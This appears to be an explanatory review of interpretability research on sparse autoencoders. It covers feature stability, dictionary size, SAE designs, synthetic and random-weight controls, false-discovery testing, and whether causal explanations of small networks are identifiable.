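The researchers then tried to predict stability from six measurements of a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier scored the stable one higher 87% of the time. How often a feature fires was a poor predictor on its own, at 61%. The best single predictor, at 82%, was crowding, which is a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded features tended to be more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to put the feature directions.

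A crowded feature may match simply because there is always some arrow nearby, whether or not it is the same feature. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared when the features fired. The activity of a stable feature had a typical correlation of 0.90 with that of its match in another dictionary, but no more than 0.03 with that of the next most similar feature. Stable features therefore seem to recur individually, not just as part of a recurring region. This doesn't contradict the account of unstable features, which have no match to compare. Lim and colleagues add that firing on the same tokens doesn't prove that two features play the same causal role, and that showing this would require interventions.

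### How many features, and which design?

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training. In a larger dictionary, several more specific features often replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. Paulo and Belrose report that other researchers also split the features of an already trained SAE by training a "meta-SAE" to break them into more specific parts. Leask and colleagues concluded that SAE features are not canonical units, meaning that no dictionary size gives the one correct set of features.

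Features can split and still be real, since a "dog" feature and features for different breeds can all describe real patterns. But Paulo and Belrose also found that separate training runs share a smaller fraction of their features when the dictionaries are larger. If larger dictionaries only revealed finer detail in one structure, we would expect separate runs to find the same detail. Limited training may explain part of the lower overlap, since larger dictionaries contain more rare features and longer training increased it.

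Dennett's test suggests one way to decide when to stop splitting features. Doubling the size of a dictionary adds one bit to the name of every active feature, so an SAE that uses 64 features per token needs 64 extra bits to describe each activation. The larger dictionary is worth using if it saves more bits than that elsewhere, for example by reducing the errors. But the answer depends on how much accuracy we want, and the calculation ignores what the features do. For a causal explanation, it makes more sense to stop splitting when the parts have the same effect on what we want to explain. If collies and poodles lead to the same answer through the same intermediate steps, a single "dog" feature is enough.

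The design of an SAE also affects what it finds. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which kinds of structure suit three common designs. In a ReLU SAE, a feature fires when the activation lies on one side of a flat boundary, as it does in a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each feature. Both designs therefore suit properties that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. They don't suit a property that the network marks with a vector of medium length, because no single flat boundary separates medium lengths from both shorter and longer ones.

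Only a limited number of TopK features can be active at once, so they compete, which makes their boundaries more flexible. A TopK SAE assumes that properties can be separated by their angle and that every property needs the same number of directions. Hindupur and colleagues argue that no design suits every kind of structure, and that changing the design can reveal some concepts and hide others. They built an SAE that makes neither assumption and found concepts that other SAEs had missed.

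These results concern features that an SAE misses, and an SAE can miss some features without inventing the ones it finds. Researchers can use artificial data to test whether an SAE also returns features that were never there, because they know which directions they used to produce the data.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs they tested captured about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all common ones. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered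 three of the 3,200.

A small change in settings can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the true directions with 20 features per input but 23.4% with 50. Researchers studying a real network don't know the right number, and they can't conclude from good reconstruction that they have found it. Most of the directions in a dictionary could therefore help rebuild the activations without corresponding to anything that produced them.

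### Features in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so features that explain its activations cannot describe anything learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model label a sample of the features, and tested whether it could use the labels to identify the tokens on which each feature fired.

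In many cases, the labels worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for the largest. The labels did little better than chance only in another control, where the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

One possible explanation is that text already has the kind of structure that SAEs look for, since most words and topics are absent from most passages. Random weights may preserve this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where D contains a list of directions and z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

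Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but the same short list z still describes the result. An SAE could find a real pattern here, in Dennett's sense, even though the pattern comes from the text and the network has not learned to use it. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random layers with a non-linear step can make activations easier to describe with short lists like z.

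They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The features from random models mostly fired on one token or a few, whereas those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could still score well, but the proportion of stable features fell sharply. This is good evidence that training produces many of the stable features in the normal GPT-2.

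Korznikov and colleagues tested a different kind of control, in which the network was trained normally but part of the SAE was not. In one version, they fixed the directions that features add to the activation at random values. In another, they let these directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting values at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B, the controls scored close to ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of causal editing.

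The best results came from the version in which the directions could move. This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value and still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for causal editing fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the variance explained was 58%, compared with about 85% for an ordinary SAE. Learning the directions therefore improves the results, but by less than one would expect if high scores required finding the network's real units.

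The result on editing affects causal explanations most directly. In that test, researchers try to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people there speak. They train a mask that selects which features to copy from a prompt about another city. With more than 70,000 feature directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, many different selections can add up to nearly the same change in the activation. A successful edit therefore shows that the total change has the right effect, but not that each selected feature is a separate cause.

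### Testing for false discoveries

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested so many small regions of the brain, without correcting for the number of tests, that some appeared to respond by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. In one of their examples, a probe using the activations of a language model with random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive or negative.

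Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against an alternative. The simplest alternative is that training made no difference. To test this, a researcher could apply the same method to 99 copies of the network with different random weights. If training made no difference, the real network would have only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of them. When Méloux and colleagues applied such a test to probes, it eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. They call passing this test a very low bar, since an explanation can describe something the network learned and still be wrong about how the network uses it. They also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is, as is done with margins of error in clinical trials.

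Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to limit false discoveries among features directly. The study tested which of the 512 most active features in an SAE for Pythia-70M helped predict whether a film-review sentence was positive or negative. For each feature, Enkhbayar created a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no extra information about the sentiment, and then gave a classifier all the features and their knockoffs together.

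A feature's score W is the weight the classifier gives it minus the weight it gives the knockoff, ignoring signs. A useless feature should lose to its knockoff as often as it wins. The number of features that lose by at least t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones win by that much. The method chooses the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

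With a threshold of 0.158, 129 features passed. On average, no more than 10% of the features selected this way should be false discoveries, provided the knockoffs imitate the real features well. Enkhbayar modelled the features with a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for features that are often exactly zero.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the method limits only how many uninformative features pass, so informative ones may fail too. A feature that carries no information about sentiment may also be important for something else. A more serious problem for a causal explanation is that people supplied the sentiment labels, so the test shows which features are related to the text's sentiment, not which ones the model uses. Even a network with random weights might have features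 that pass, since a probe on such a network can partly predict sentiment.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether causal tests reduce the possible explanations of a network to one, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. This amounts to testing whether explanations are identifiable, the term statisticians use for a quantity that the available data can determine uniquely.

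Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. These algorithms give the same answers but have different intermediate steps.

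The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part, or more than 45,000 in total. In a second search, they started with two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested the matches with interchange interventions, which replace the neurons' values with their values on other inputs. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

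The problem grew with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of interpretations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

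These totals exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers count the same algorithm in two different groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations. The first search also shows only that each part is enough on its own, and a network can have several such parts without any conflict between explanations. But the second search found that two different algorithms can both pass a standard causal test on the same network, which is harder to explain away. Unlike Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps, this result involves a trained network whose neurons the researchers could search directly.

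Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which can be formulated using either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations refer to different quantities but give the same predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them. The comparison fits only some explanations of a network. Suppose that, according to one account, certain neurons represent "both inputs are 1", and we change those neurons. A rival account may imply a different result, so that the experiment can distinguish the two, or it may imply nothing about those neurons, which makes it incomplete. The researchers suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation would have to account for all the states of the network and give causal reasons for leaving anything out.

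### One structure at several grains, or none?

Dictionaries may disagree because they describe one causal structure at different levels of detail or from different angles. A more sceptical interpretation is that some of them describe no causal structure in the network.

The work on stability mostly supports the view that the features are in the network. About half of the features in the GPT-2 dictionaries recur in nearly every run, and removing them does the most damage. Very few features recur when the network has random weights. Where individual features don't recur, the region they occupy sometimes does.

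But stability only shows that a feature doesn't depend on the starting weights. It could still depend on the method, because every run uses the same training loss. If the sparsity penalty favours merging two properties that usually occur together, or favours feature absorption, it will do so in every run. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn that recurrence does not confirm what a feature means. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, one of the ReLU SAEs had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it captured less of the variance than TopK. That its training reached the same result more reliably is not a good reason to think its features were more real. Recurrence across different designs is better evidence that a feature is in the network, because the designs make different assumptions.

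The controls with random networks and random directions give less direct support to the sceptical interpretation. They show that a method can produce good labels and successful edits without finding the right units, which makes those tests weaker evidence, but they do not show that the features in trained networks are artefacts. The artificial data provide stronger support, because the true directions were known and most SAEs missed nearly all of them. The XOR networks show that an explanation can pass a causal test without establishing which algorithm the network uses.

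Each interpretation is probably right about some features, so it is more useful to ask how to tell which interpretation fits a given feature. If two descriptions capture the same structure, we should be able to translate one into the other, and both should predict the same result for every intervention that both describe. A "dog" feature and features for breeds could meet this condition. Smith's two dictionaries for coloured shapes would fail it if they predicted different results when only the colour changes.

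The Dallas explanation may depend less on individual features than it appears to, because the researchers grouped related features by hand. Two transcoders might split "Texas" into different features while their "Texas" groups covered roughly the same directions. Researchers could test this by training several transcoders with different starting weights and designs, and choosing a "Texas" and a "California" group in each before running any interventions. If swapping "Texas" for "California" changed Haiku's answer to "Sacramento" in every case, and suppressing each "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but not "say a capital", the explanation would not depend on any one transcoder. If only the original groups worked, some of the structure in the diagram would probably have come from the original transcoder.
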